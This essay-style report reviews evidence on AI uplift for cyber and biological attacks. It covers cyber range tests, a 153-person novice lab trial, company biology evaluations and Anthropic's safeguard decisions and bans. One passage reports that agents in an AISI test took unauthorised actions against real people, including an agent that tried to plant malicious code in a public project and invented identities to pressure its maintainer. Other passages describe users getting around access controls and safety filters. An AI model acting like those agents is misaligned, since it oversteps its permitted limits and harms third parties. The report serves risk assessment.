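The most direct evidence would come from real companies that agree to be attacked. Suppose twenty companies let both an AI agent and a professional tester try to break in, without warning their security staff. If the agent succeeded mainly at the companies whose networks most resembled the simulated networks it had beaten, the simulations would be measuring skill that carries over to real networks. AISI has taken a step in this direction by trying a model on a test copy of its own research platform, in a defended cloud environment. The exercise uncovered several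 real flaws, including one that let attackers impersonate other users.

### What the missing defenders leave unknown

Zero Energy had software that protected individual computers automatically, but no person or AI system responded to the attack. In a company with a security team, someone might notice strange activity and disconnect the affected machines. How much this would help depends on how quickly the team notices.

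Suppose defenders have a 10% chance of noticing an attack in each hour and always stop it when they do. An attack that takes 42.6 hours, GPT-6 Astra's median, would have about a 1% chance of finishing. The chance would be about 20% at GPT-6.2 Astra's median of 15.4 hours, and 57% for the fastest run. The 10% figure is invented, and a model that tried to stay hidden might work more slowly. But the example shows why a faster model can be more dangerous even if both models always succeed on an undefended range.

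Some evidence suggests that models are improving less at staying hidden than at breaking in. In Irregular's tests of evasion, GPT-6 Astra scored 52% and GPT-5.6 Sol 51%, although on Zero Energy one always succeeded and the other always failed. The NCSC describes the AI-driven attacks it has seen as noisy and easy to detect, but warns that future tools may be stealthier. Both suggest that a good security team would stop many of these attacks. But many organisations don't have one, and an attacker who can afford $168 per attempt can target many of them.

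The closest thing to a test against human defenders happened by accident. In July 2026, AISI gave agents open internet access during a range test, and in 10 of 122 runs the agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent using Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused to accept it. AISI found no resulting harm, but it says that in several cases the agents nearly succeeded and the outcome depended on people being vigilant.

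## The laboratory trial with 153 novices

A model can attack a simulated company network by itself, but it needs a person to do laboratory work. Benchmarks therefore leave out much of what makes biology difficult, such as keeping cells alive or noticing that an experiment has gone wrong. In the summer of 2025, the research nonprofit Active Site tested whether chatbots could help beginners with such work. Its trial was the largest public one of its kind when Hong and colleagues published the results in February 2026.

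### What the participants did

Active Site recruited 153 people in the Boston area, most of them undergraduates, who had no more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Half came from biological subjects, so many knew some biology but had little laboratory experience. The organisers randomly chose 77 people who could use both AI and the internet, while the other 76 could use only the internet. Both groups worked without instructors in a fully equipped laboratory, in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

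The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without their safety classifiers (filters that detect and block dangerous requests). All participants had four hours of training in using chatbots before the organisers divided them into groups. Nobody could email or message an expert, and the rules forbade studying at home.

The trial had five tasks: measuring tiny volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, using cells to produce a virus, and measuring the amount of RNA in a sample. Together they model the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The materials were low-risk, and the virus causes no disease and cannot reproduce by itself. The organisers also kept the tasks separate, so that the product of one was not used in the next.

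For each task, participants received a goal but no instructions. They had to find a method and pick the right materials from a list that also contained irrelevant ones. The scientists who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from. Before the trial began, the organisers registered their main measure of success, which was completing all three "core" tasks: cell culture, DNA assembly and virus production.

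Active Site supplied participants with a laboratory and everything in it, an advantage a real attacker would lack. But a real attacker could take longer than 156 hours, read at home and ask other people for help. The success rates are useful for comparing the two groups, but not for estimating what share of would-be attackers would succeed.

### The results

Only nine people completed all three core tasks. Four were in the AI group (5.2% of that group) and five were in the group with the internet alone (6.6%). The registered test of whether the AI group did better gave a P value of 0.759. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to AI about three-quarters of the time.

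| Task | Success with AI | Success with internet only | Difference in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | 81.8% | 77.6% | +4 (−9 to 17) |
| Cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% | +14 (−2 to 28) |
| DNA assembly | 15.6% | 18.4% | −3 (−15 to 9) |
| Virus production | 18.2% | 11.8% | +6 (−5 to 18) |
| Measuring RNA | 10.4% | 6.6% | +4 (−6 to 13) |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | −1 (−10 to 7) |

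None of these differences is statistically significant, but the difference in cell culture came close (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the cell culture gap was wider (79.7% against 62.5%) and significant (P = 0.025). The AI group also succeeded at this task about six days sooner on average. This supports the view that AI helped, but it isn't separate confirmation, because a group that succeeds more often within a fixed period will usually also have a shorter average time.

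In the chat logs, participants got usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture, but for DNA assembly the models often produced wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. This may explain why the tasks turned out differently.

Hong and colleagues also split the last four tasks into smaller steps and counted how many people reached each one. The AI group was ahead at 21 of 22 steps and behind only at the final step of DNA assembly. (Active Site reports 16 of 17 in its own summary of the trial.) This is weaker evidence than it sounds because anyone who reaches the fourth step of a task has normally passed the first three, so a lead of a few people at the start can reappear at every later step. In a statistical model that used each person's furthest step, the probability that AI helped was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

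Another statistical model, which combined the results of all five tasks, estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). By this estimate, there is roughly an 85% chance that AI helped at least a little. Hong and colleagues added this analysis after the trial because very few people had succeeded, so it deserves less weight than the test they had registered beforehand.

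The way people used the chatbots may have limited the benefit. They sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but 40% of them never uploaded a picture, though a photograph of an experiment might have helped a model find the problem. But people who used AI more were not clearly more successful at cell culture. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because hand movements are easier to learn by watching. Over the eight weeks, the AI group came to see AI as less helpful, while the people without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

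### How many people the trial needed

With so few successes, small accidents matter. Two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead, at 7.8% against 6.6%.

The usual way to judge whether a trial is large enough is to calculate its power, which is the probability that it will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Researchers often aim for 80%. For a comparison of two success rates, the number of people needed in each group is approximately

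n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ is the success rate without AI and p₂ is the rate with it. The 1.645 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5% in a one-sided test, and the 0.842 sets the power at 80%. If AI doubled the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, the formula would give 6.18 × 0.176 ÷ 0.00436, or about 250 people per group. The trial had 76 and 77.

The trial's organisers expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. With about 75 people per group, they would have had a 90% chance of detecting a gap that large. But the tasks turned out to be much harder than the pilot tests had suggested. Hong and colleagues calculate that, given the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a near-doubling of that rate, to about 12%.

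The lack of a significant difference therefore does not show that AI gave no help. The 95% interval for the core tasks runs from a loss of 10 percentage points to a gain of 7, so AI could have doubled the success rate or lowered it. The trial does rule out the gain of more than 20 points that the organisers had planned for. It is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most beginners into competent virologists within eight weeks, but weak evidence about smaller effects.

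A smaller effect could still matter. Raising the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2% would leave most people failing, but it would roughly double the expected harm if each success could start an epidemic.

A trial could detect smaller effects if it used tasks that about half of the participants complete. It would need about 160 people per group to detect a gap like the one in cell culture, compared with about 1,300 to detect a 1.4-fold increase from 6.6%. But an easier task resembles only part of what an attacker would have to do.

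### What forecasters had expected

Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the trial's results before they were known (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). They asked 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Most expected AI to help far more than it did.

| Who | Predicted success with internet only (median) | Predicted success with AI (median) |
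|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists' forecasts were furthest from the result, mainly because they greatly overestimated how easy the tasks would be for beginners. They may have forgotten how hard the work was when they were learning it. But the groups of forecasters were small, so the trial doesn't settle whether superforecasters generally predict such results better than specialists.

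Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters how likely people were to cause a major disease outbreak in 2028, deliberately or by accident. They defined "major" as at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Of the 65 who answered again after learning the results, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

A small revision seems about right. The trial gave forecasters a reason to lower their estimates of how much mid-2025 models help beginners, but it could not show how many people would attempt an attack or how good the models of 2028 would be. When Parry and colleagues asked the forecasters to imagine a repeat in which 25% of the AI group and 5% of the internet group succeeded, the median estimate of the outbreak risk rose to 0.7%, which means that a fivefold increase in laboratory successes only about doubled the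 estimated risk.

After seeing the results, the forecasters did not expect much from newer models. Their median forecast for the AI group was 7% if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026 and 11% if it did so in 2030.

### Wrong advice or clumsy hands

The trial's result has two possible explanations. The models may have given good advice, but the novices lacked "tacit knowledge", the practical know-how people pick up by working in a laboratory. If so, better models might not help much. Or the advice itself may have been poor, in which case better models could make a large difference.

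In November 2026, researchers at RAND and the nonprofit SecureBio published evidence for the second explanation. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans) examines the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks for the DNA assembly task. Before doing any laboratory work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a set of 17 and decide how to join them. They could do this planning entirely on a computer, so it should have suited a chatbot well.

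Of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials, 12 made the correct products. The notebooks showed that 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination of pieces in their last attempt, and four more used the right pieces with the wrong method. Of the remaining 29, who could have succeeded, 12 did (41%). The original analysis had suggested that most people failed at the bench, because 56 of the 60 had requested the right pieces. But many of those 56 had also requested wrong ones.

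If all 60 had started with the right pieces and method and 41% had succeeded, about 25 people would have completed the task rather than 12. That estimate is probably too high, because those who chose correctly may also have been better at the laboratory work. Still, bad choices at the computer clearly explain a large part of the failures.

These figures cover only the AI group, so we can't tell from them whether its members chose badly more often than the internet-only group, which completed the task at a slightly higher rate. It is also hard to know how much of the problem was due to the models and how much to vague questions from people who did not know what to ask. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the mid-2025 models performed much worse on low-quality prompts than 2026 models do.

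They also found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that had held participants back. This is a good reason to expect a larger effect if someone repeats the trial, and it makes the forecast of 7% for 2026 look rather low. But they compared only the advice, and nobody in the comparison followed the newer advice in a laboratory. DNA assembly was also only one of the three core tasks, and if people get past it more often, more may fail at virus production instead.

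SecureBio researchers Jia, Bostock and Mak argue against relying on tacit knowledge for protection. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, they argue that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. The trial gives them some support, since 55% of the internet group learned to grow human cells without a teacher or a chatbot. Hong and colleagues had expected this task to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor. But fewer than 7% of the same group completed all three core tasks in the eight weeks, even with the right materials at hand.

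### Two other trials with novices

AI helped beginners much more in a study done entirely on computers. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 people difficult questions and coding problems from eight biology benchmarks, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. People with AI did better on seven of the eight. On the Virology Capabilities Test, they scored 27.7%, compared with 5.1% for people with the internet alone and 22.2% for experts without AI.

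The ratio of 4.16 mentioned earlier comes from this study. It is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a right answer rather than the probability. Accuracy itself rose by a factor of about 3.5, from about 5% to just over 17%. That is still a large improvement, and it is very unlikely to be due to chance, since the 95% interval for the odds ratio is 2.63 to 6.87.

The study has some weaknesses. Only ten people answered the written questions, each of them many times, while the other 47 worked on the coding tasks. The organisers also relied partly on trust to keep the comparison group away from AI. But the effect is so large that neither problem is likely to explain all of it.

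The only benchmark on which AI showed no gain was a long virology problem. People with AI scored 53.4% and people without it scored 58.2%, a difference too small to mean much. Zhang and colleagues had given everyone the scientific paper that described the key method, and they suspect that this removed most of the advantage of having AI. If they are right, much of the models' benefit on the other benchmarks came from finding and explaining information.

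Models working alone often scored higher than novices using AI. On a molecular biology test, the best model scored 49.2%, while people with AI scored 25.3%. A person could do well on such a test by copying a good model's answers, but in a laboratory they have to turn an answer into something that works, and they find out about a mistake only days later, if at all. This probably explains part of the difference between the two studies. Another part may be that success at the core tasks required a long series of correct decisions, whereas each benchmark question was independent of the others.

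The Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States ran a smaller test before Active Site published its results. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten employees with no laboratory experience to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. Five could use OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and the other five could use only the internet.

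On the first attempt, three people in the AI group completed the work, compared with one in the other group. After a second attempt, the totals were four and three, and chemical tests confirmed the right protein for three and two of them, respectively. If AI made no difference, a gap as large as the one on the first attempt would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. Specialists also gave hints to people who were stuck, which would have made the groups more alike.

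The organisers' observations were the more useful part of the pilot. In early sessions, a version of ChatGPT that could talk and see repeatedly told people to press a red button on machines that didn't have one. Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that uplift studies should focus on how people use AI and where they go wrong, rather than on statistical significance. The SecureBio and RAND reanalysis shows how much such records can explain. But a government would need a large trial to find out whether AI doubles the number of people who succeed, because a description of ten people can't establish that.

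### The cost and the delay

Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, according to an essay by one of the organisers, published by METR. One well-known biology benchmark cost more to develop, at $2.9 million. According to the essay, skilled staff are harder to find than funding. A trial with 250 people in each group would cost about $6.2 million at the same average cost per participant, but the actual cost would probably be lower because many costs are fixed.

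The delay is harder to overcome, because AI companies typically have a few days or weeks between finishing a model and deciding how to release it. Four new frontier models came out during the eight-week trial. The organisers gave participants GPT-5 on 7 August and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, but the trial ended on 22 August, so the results mostly reflect models that were already available in June. Those models were at least eight months old when Hong and colleagues published. By contrast, AISI's median test of GPT-6.2 Astra on its hardest cyber range took less than a day.

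Companies could once avoid this problem by pointing to benchmarks. If a model scored below virologists on a virology test, they could reasonably conclude that it would not help an attacker much. Models now outscore experts on most of these tests, and a high score doesn't show whether a model would give an attacker much help. Companies have had similar difficulty using their own biology tests to rule out dangerous help.

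The METR essay proposes running a large trial about every six months and using the results to check the faster tests that companies run on each model. If a trial found that AI had become more helpful than the benchmarks suggested, companies could strengthen the safeguards on models they had already released. This is sensible for models that a company runs on its own computers, but it would not work for open-weight models, which people can keep using whatever a later trial finds. The essay also recommends that companies build safeguards before a trial shows a need for them, since good filters can take months to develop.

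### The missing trial with trained biologists

By early December 2026, nobody seems to have publicly reported a repeat of the trial with 2026 models, although Active Site says it intends to run more trials. There also seems to be no published randomised trial of how much AI helps trained biologists in the laboratory.

This second gap may be more serious. A trained biologist already has the practical skills that most of the novices lacked, can recognise bad advice, and knows what to ask next, so less help might be enough for them to attempt something new. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the research, suggests that specialists mostly gain speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting, while experts from neighbouring fields may use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge.

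The closest recent evidence is a 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which Hall describes in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*. The report found that researchers use AI a great deal but that it helps less in the laboratory. It is not a trial, so it can't show how the same researchers would have done without AI.

Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) tested in *LabBench* whether 2026 models could decide which experiment to run next. They took 20 decisions from the records of real laboratories, gave each model the evidence available at the time, and compared its choice with the scientists' choice. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%. The models interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. However, the scientists' choice may not have been the only good one, and the models often showed that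 they had the necessary knowledge after a single sentence of advice. A model that scores badly by itself might therefore still be quite useful to an expert, who could supply that advice.

A trial with experts would be harder to design. Novices are fairly similar because none of them can do the work, but experts range from recent graduates to professors with twenty years in virology. In a small trial, chance could easily put the better scientists in one group. Experts are also harder to recruit, and they may complete any standard task without help, which would leave no room for AI to raise the success rate.

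The organisers could get around this by having each biologist do two similar, harmless tasks, one with AI and one without, in random order. Each person would be their own comparison, and the organisers could measure the time taken as well as success. What people learned from the AI in the first task might also help them in the second, but the organisers could check for this by comparing those who had AI first with those who had it second.

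## Company biology tests that could not rule out help

AI companies have tested how much their models help trained biologists with written plans rather than laboratory work. The participants write a plan and specialists grade it. This takes days or weeks instead of months, so a company can finish before it releases a model. The earliest studies of this kind found little effect, and by the end of 2025 nobody had shown that a chatbot had helped anyone make a biological weapon. Several companies had nevertheless put extra biology safeguards on their models by then.

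### The planning studies of 2024

In one of the first such studies, RAND had 15 teams role-play planning a biological attack. Some teams could use a chatbot as well as the internet, and the others had only the internet. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, a 2026 study by Amazon researchers and outside weapons specialists, reports that the two groups' plans did not differ significantly in viability (P = 0.64). The chatbots dated from the summer of 2023 and sometimes refused to help. With so few teams, the study could have detected only a very large effect.

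In January 2024, OpenAI published a larger study of 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Some of each group were given a version of GPT-4 that refused less often than the public one. With the model, the biologists' answers scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy on a 10-point scale and the students' scored 0.25 points higher, but neither gain was statistically significant. If the difference between the groups was real, the model gave more help to people who already knew a lot of biology, which is a problem for company frameworks that focus on novices.

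### Virology scores above the experts

Benchmarks had given companies an easier way to argue that their models were safe, but that argument stopped working in 2025, when models began to outscore experts. Expert virologists averaged 22.1% on the Virology Capabilities Test. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 scored 39.7% in February 2025, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 48.3% a year later, and Claude Mythos Preview scored 57.4% in April 2026. In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, Anthropic notes that all its tested models beat the experts and that it now gives the score only "to measure trend".

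Longer tests gave similar results. Anthropic has two tasks in which a model must work through the whole process of obtaining a pathogen, and it considers a score above 0.80 notable. Mythos Preview scored 0.81 and 0.94. After scores like these, companies could no longer use the tests as evidence that their models were safe, though the scores added little evidence that the models were dangerous.

### The release of Claude Opus 4

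Anthropic faced this problem in May 2025, when it was about to release Claude Opus 4. Its Responsible Scaling Policy called for stronger safeguards on any model that could significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use biological or similar weapons. According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections*, the policy also called for these safeguards if the company had "not yet determined" that a model was far enough below that threshold.

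The main evidence about human users came from a trial that gave people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Each group had 8 to 10 people, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025). One group had only the internet, while others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans.

| Group | Average score | Compared with internet only |
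|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11 | 1.70 times |
| Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13 | 2.53 times |
| Anthropic's mark for stronger safeguards | About 70% | 2.8 times |

Opus 4's average of 63% fell short of the 70% needed, but not by enough to be reassuring. If the ±13 is a margin of error, the true average could be anywhere from 50% to 76%. The internet group's score was uncertain too. If its true average was 22%, Opus 4's 63% would be almost 2.9 times as high. Sonnet 4's range goes up to only 53%, and Anthropic released that model with its ordinary safeguards.

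Other evidence was mixed. Deloitte's biosecurity staff questioned the models for three days and thought Opus 4 substantially increased the risk at some stages of acquiring a weapon. But they also found critical errors that would stop many people from succeeding, and every participant in the trial made at least one critical mistake.

Anthropic applied the stronger safeguards, which it calls ASL-3, and said it did not know whether the model needed them. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, said in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* that the company worried the model could help a novice terrorist, and that it was "close enough that we can't rule it out". At the time, Anthropic described the possibility of AI helping people to obtain and use such weapons as "not yet empirically established", though it has since banned accounts over biological misuse.

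The new safeguards included classifiers for a narrow class of dangerous content, meant to stop sustained, multi-step help with a weapon rather than single facts that anyone can look up. Anthropic also added protections against theft of the model, because a thief could run it without the classifiers.

The company called the step provisional and said it might relax the safeguards if further tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold. It has instead required them for every later model of similar or greater ability. Other developers reasoned similarly. Multiple companies added safeguards in 2025 after tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), the press release for Bengio and colleagues' report. Yet when the Future of Life Institute compared seven developers in July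 2025, it credited only Anthropic with a trial on human participants.

### Who has to prove what

A company can add safeguards only if it has evidence that a model is dangerous, or add them unless it has evidence that the model is safe. The choice matters most when a test is inconclusive, as small biology trials usually are.

The Amazon study used the first kind of criterion. People with a little scientific training wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. Some had the model from the start, some had only public tools, and some wrote a plan without the model and revised it with the model the next day. Specialists graded the plans without knowing who had used AI. The researchers counted the model's help as "material" only if it improved the plans by a statistically significant and meaningful amount. They confirmed such help only for radiological weapons, which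 spread radioactive substances.

An unclear result for biology does not meet that criterion, but it would have triggered safeguards under Anthropic's rule of May 2025. The laboratory trial with 153 novices would not have satisfied Anthropic's rule either, because its results did not rule out that AI had doubled the success rate.

The best argument for making companies show that their models are safe is the size of the possible harm. Anthropic's February report cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States about $16 trillion. Suppose biology safeguards cost $160 million a year, an invented figure. They would be worth it if they lowered the yearly chance of a comparable pandemic by 1 in 100,000. But such arithmetic can justify almost any precaution against a large enough disaster, so someone still has to argue that the safeguards lower the risk by that much. They would lower it less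 if an attacker could switch to an open-weight model.

The safeguards also hinder legitimate science. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company cut the number of biology requests it blocked on that model by about 85% to reduce false alarms. It evidently thought most of the earlier blocks were unnecessary. It kept the blocks on areas such as virology and toxicology, where harmless and dangerous work can look alike. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* gives the example of captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed from toxic components of snake venom.

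A less obvious drawback is that companies may stop measuring. Once Anthropic had decided to protect all its strongest models, another novice trial could hardly change what it did. It now reserves these expensive trials for weaker models that might not need the safeguards, and in February 2026 it was still using the Opus 4 result to describe Opus 4.6. This is a sensible way to spend a testing budget, but it leaves outsiders with little evidence on how much the newest models help novices. They need that evidence to judge whether the safeguards' benefits outweigh their drawbacks.

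### Trials with PhD biologists

Anthropic continued to test its strongest models on experts. The most detailed results are in the system card (the technical report that accompanies a new model) for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April 2026. Biologists with PhD-level training but no background in weapons had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for producing a difficult virus from synthetic DNA. The method was already in the scientific literature. Graders scored each protocol and checked it for 18 critical failures, any of which would ruin the procedure.

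The 12 people with Mythos Preview scored an average of 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.37 for the six people who had only the internet. Anthropic describes the difference as significant. But no one wrote a complete protocol, and even the best attempt had two critical failures.

| Who wrote the protocol | Number of protocols | Average critical failures, out of 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 5.6 |
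| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Mythos Preview alone | 5 | 4.0 |

Anthropic had decided that an average below 1.8 failures would be notable, and the result was well above that. The differences between models are harder to interpret. The group with Opus 4.5 did better than the group with the newer Opus 4.6, but it had four days to use its 16 hours, while the other groups had three.

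Ratios are no more reliable here. Mythos Preview's score was 1.7 times that of the internet group, while the older Opus 4.5's was 1.97 times that of a different internet group. With a control group of six, one or two unusually able people can change the ratio a lot.

The last row of the table may be the most worrying because Mythos Preview working alone did about as well as biologists who used it. This suggests that the biologists corrected few of its mistakes, and that a person with less training might not have done much worse on this task. But that person would still have had to carry out the protocol, and Anthropic points out that this work is hard even for experts.

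In a second trial, ten biologists used the model to plan a catastrophic biological scenario. The external graders found no plan that was both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed. Anthropic mentions no control group for this trial, so the trial is better evidence of the plans' quality than of how much the model helped.

More than a dozen specialists also questioned the model directly and rated its help from 0 to 4. The median rating was 2, meaning the model saved an expert meaningful time. Two biology experts gave it a 3, meaning its help was comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and nobody gave it a 4. Several thought the model helped most with subjects the user knew least about, but one warned that people may simply fail to notice errors outside their own field.

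### The threshold for novel weapons

Anthropic has two biology thresholds. The lower one covers helping people who have basic training make known weapons, and the higher one covers helping expert teams make new weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19. Both also cover chemical weapons.

In April 2026, the higher threshold applied to models that could "significantly help" such teams. Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview was below it, but admitted that on a very literal reading many models already met it, because they made scientists more productive in general. The company said it would probably revise the wording. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* reports that it had done so by late May and that Anthropic calls the change a clarification. To meet the threshold, a model now has to "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise, according to The Next Web's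 *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

Anthropic's case for new wording was reasonable, since a threshold that every good research tool meets is useless. But the change made a practical difference almost immediately. In June, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* system card called the judgement on novel weapons "much less clear" than before, and said that without safeguards Mythos 5 could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". That sounds very much like the old threshold. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objects that the new version considers only whether a model can replace scarce experts, and not other ways it could help. For example, a model might be dangerous because it let an already competent team work three times as fast, even if it replaced nobody.

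In September 2026, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached its lower threshold, significant help with known weapons. In November, it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold, which covers novel weapons. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic offers the public the same underlying model under the name Fable 5.2, with biology safeguards, while approved organisations can apply for Mythos.

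The expert tests of Mythos 5.2 showed another modest improvement. Graders estimated that people would need 15 working days to reproduce the participants' reports without the model, up from 8.4 days for Opus 5.5 (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*). In one exercise on viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished in 16 hours without the model. Yet no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still misjudged which ideas were new and which details mattered.

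Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic's decision but doubts the method. He thinks someone will eventually find a way around the models' typical failures, and he is "not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance". He also wants Anthropic to say what result would have triggered the threshold. His worry is plausible, because the case for safety depends heavily on the models' poor judgement, and the *LabBench* results suggest that a user may be able to make up for some of it. A trial with a few dozen people over 16 hours could easily miss a technique that thousands of users would discover within months.

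### Grading their own models

Outside specialists do much of the grading, but Anthropic designs the tests and decides what the results mean. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of Mythos 5.2's predecessor, accepts the company's conclusion on novel weapons but objects to how the company reached it. The reviewers object that the decision rested on subjective ratings from perhaps fewer than ten experts, with only three for chemical weapons. Anthropic had let outside organisations examine the model for other risks, such as autonomy, but disclosed no such check for biology.

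The reviewers also suspect that one automated test understated the model's ability. Human participants had two to three hours to design RNA sequences, while the model had about $50 of computing. The reviewers estimate that the people had 2 to 10 times the model's resources. A test meant to show that a model is safe should give it at least as good a chance of succeeding as a determined attacker would.

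Companies can miss errors when they assess their own risks. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its biological weapons filters had not run on its contractors' chats for eleven months. Because the company introduced these filters in May 2025, the gap must still have been open in February 2026, when it rated the risk from known weapons as "very low but not negligible". It later raised that rating, though to no more than "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary. Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing the mistake, which outsiders could hardly have discovered.

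Companies also leave out much of what a reader would need to check their work. According to the Amazon study, the developers of the STREAM reporting standard examined companies' model reports and found that none met all the criteria. Some secrecy is justified, because an attacker could use a full account of a biology test to learn which steps a model handles well, where its advice goes wrong and which prompts get the best answers.

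That argument doesn't cover everything companies withhold. An attacker learns almost nothing useful from the number of participants, the control group's score or the result that would have counted as a failure, and Anthropic published many such details for Mythos Preview. Outsiders can examine the more sensitive material in confidence, as SecureBio did for one of Anthropic's recent risk reports. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose Anthropic's directors, can now demand an outside audit of these reports, but it had not done so when The Next Web wrote about the missing filters.

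## The biology researchers Anthropic banned in 2026

Trials and planning studies show what people do when researchers ask them to imitate an attacker. Until 2026, there was very little public evidence of what people with their own biological projects asked chatbots to do. The September 2026 report that describes Anthropic's cyber cases also has a chapter on five biology cases. Anthropic says that, to its knowledge, no private firm of any kind had previously published evidence that customers might be misusing its products to develop biological weapons.

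Anthropic calls the people in these cases "working scientists", whereas company frameworks focus mostly on novices. At least four of the five projects had state funding or a link to a state laboratory. The users had got around the controls that block people in countries where Anthropic does not offer its models. Anthropic withheld the names of the countries and institutions because identifying the scientists could expose them to harm.

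### Who asked for what

| Subject | User | Help sought | What the safeguards stopped | What Anthropic says Claude added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus | Scientists on a covert access platform | A grant application, and later editing | The original requests, but not the editing | Editorial help |
| Bird flu | One researcher | Planning, data analysis and writing | Use of the stronger models | "Limited" uplift, mainly clerical |
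| Orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox | A reseller's customer | A grant application | Nothing | A complete draft |
| Venoms | A state-supported researcher | Computer work aimed at new medicines | Very little | No estimate |
| Toxins | A researcher in a national programme | Computer work and progress reports | Very little | No estimate |

The chikungunya case began in May 2026, when Anthropic's biology filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The application proposed gain-of-function research, which alters an organism's genes to give it a new or stronger property. The applicants appeared to be civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military research institute. Investigators traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days, and Claude later helped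 edit documents from the same research.

The platform also sent a competitor's model the questions that Claude would refuse. Gounder (2026) points out in *Anthropic report* that Anthropic did not say which model this was or whether it answered. If it did, the scientists may have received much more help than Anthropic could see.

The bird flu researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. Because filters on the stronger models block this kind of work, the researcher used Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which are in Anthropic's weakest class of models. Anthropic thinks the project was at a very early stage, although the data suggested the group probably had samples of the virus.

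This is the only one of the five cases for which Anthropic explicitly estimates uplift. Like its cyber estimates, the estimate is a judgement made without a comparison group. It is still believable, because neither model can do biology at an expert's level.

In the orthopoxvirus case, the much stronger Opus 5 drafted an entire grant application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis and experimental design. The filter let the request through because the stated aim was to weaken the virus. A scientist would normally need far longer to write the application, but saving time on writing doesn't show that the laboratory work would go any faster.

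Anthropic's filter did little to hinder the two toxin projects, which Anthropic says was by design. The filter is meant to stop novices from making known weapons that could cause a catastrophe, and these researchers were studying new compounds that might become medicines. Anthropic banned their accounts for breaking its regional rules.

These cases offer some evidence about trained biologists, who have been missing from the randomised laboratory trials. They show that such people want to use AI for planning, analysis and paperwork, and will go to some trouble to get it. It is unclear from the cases how much more the scientists achieved by using AI.

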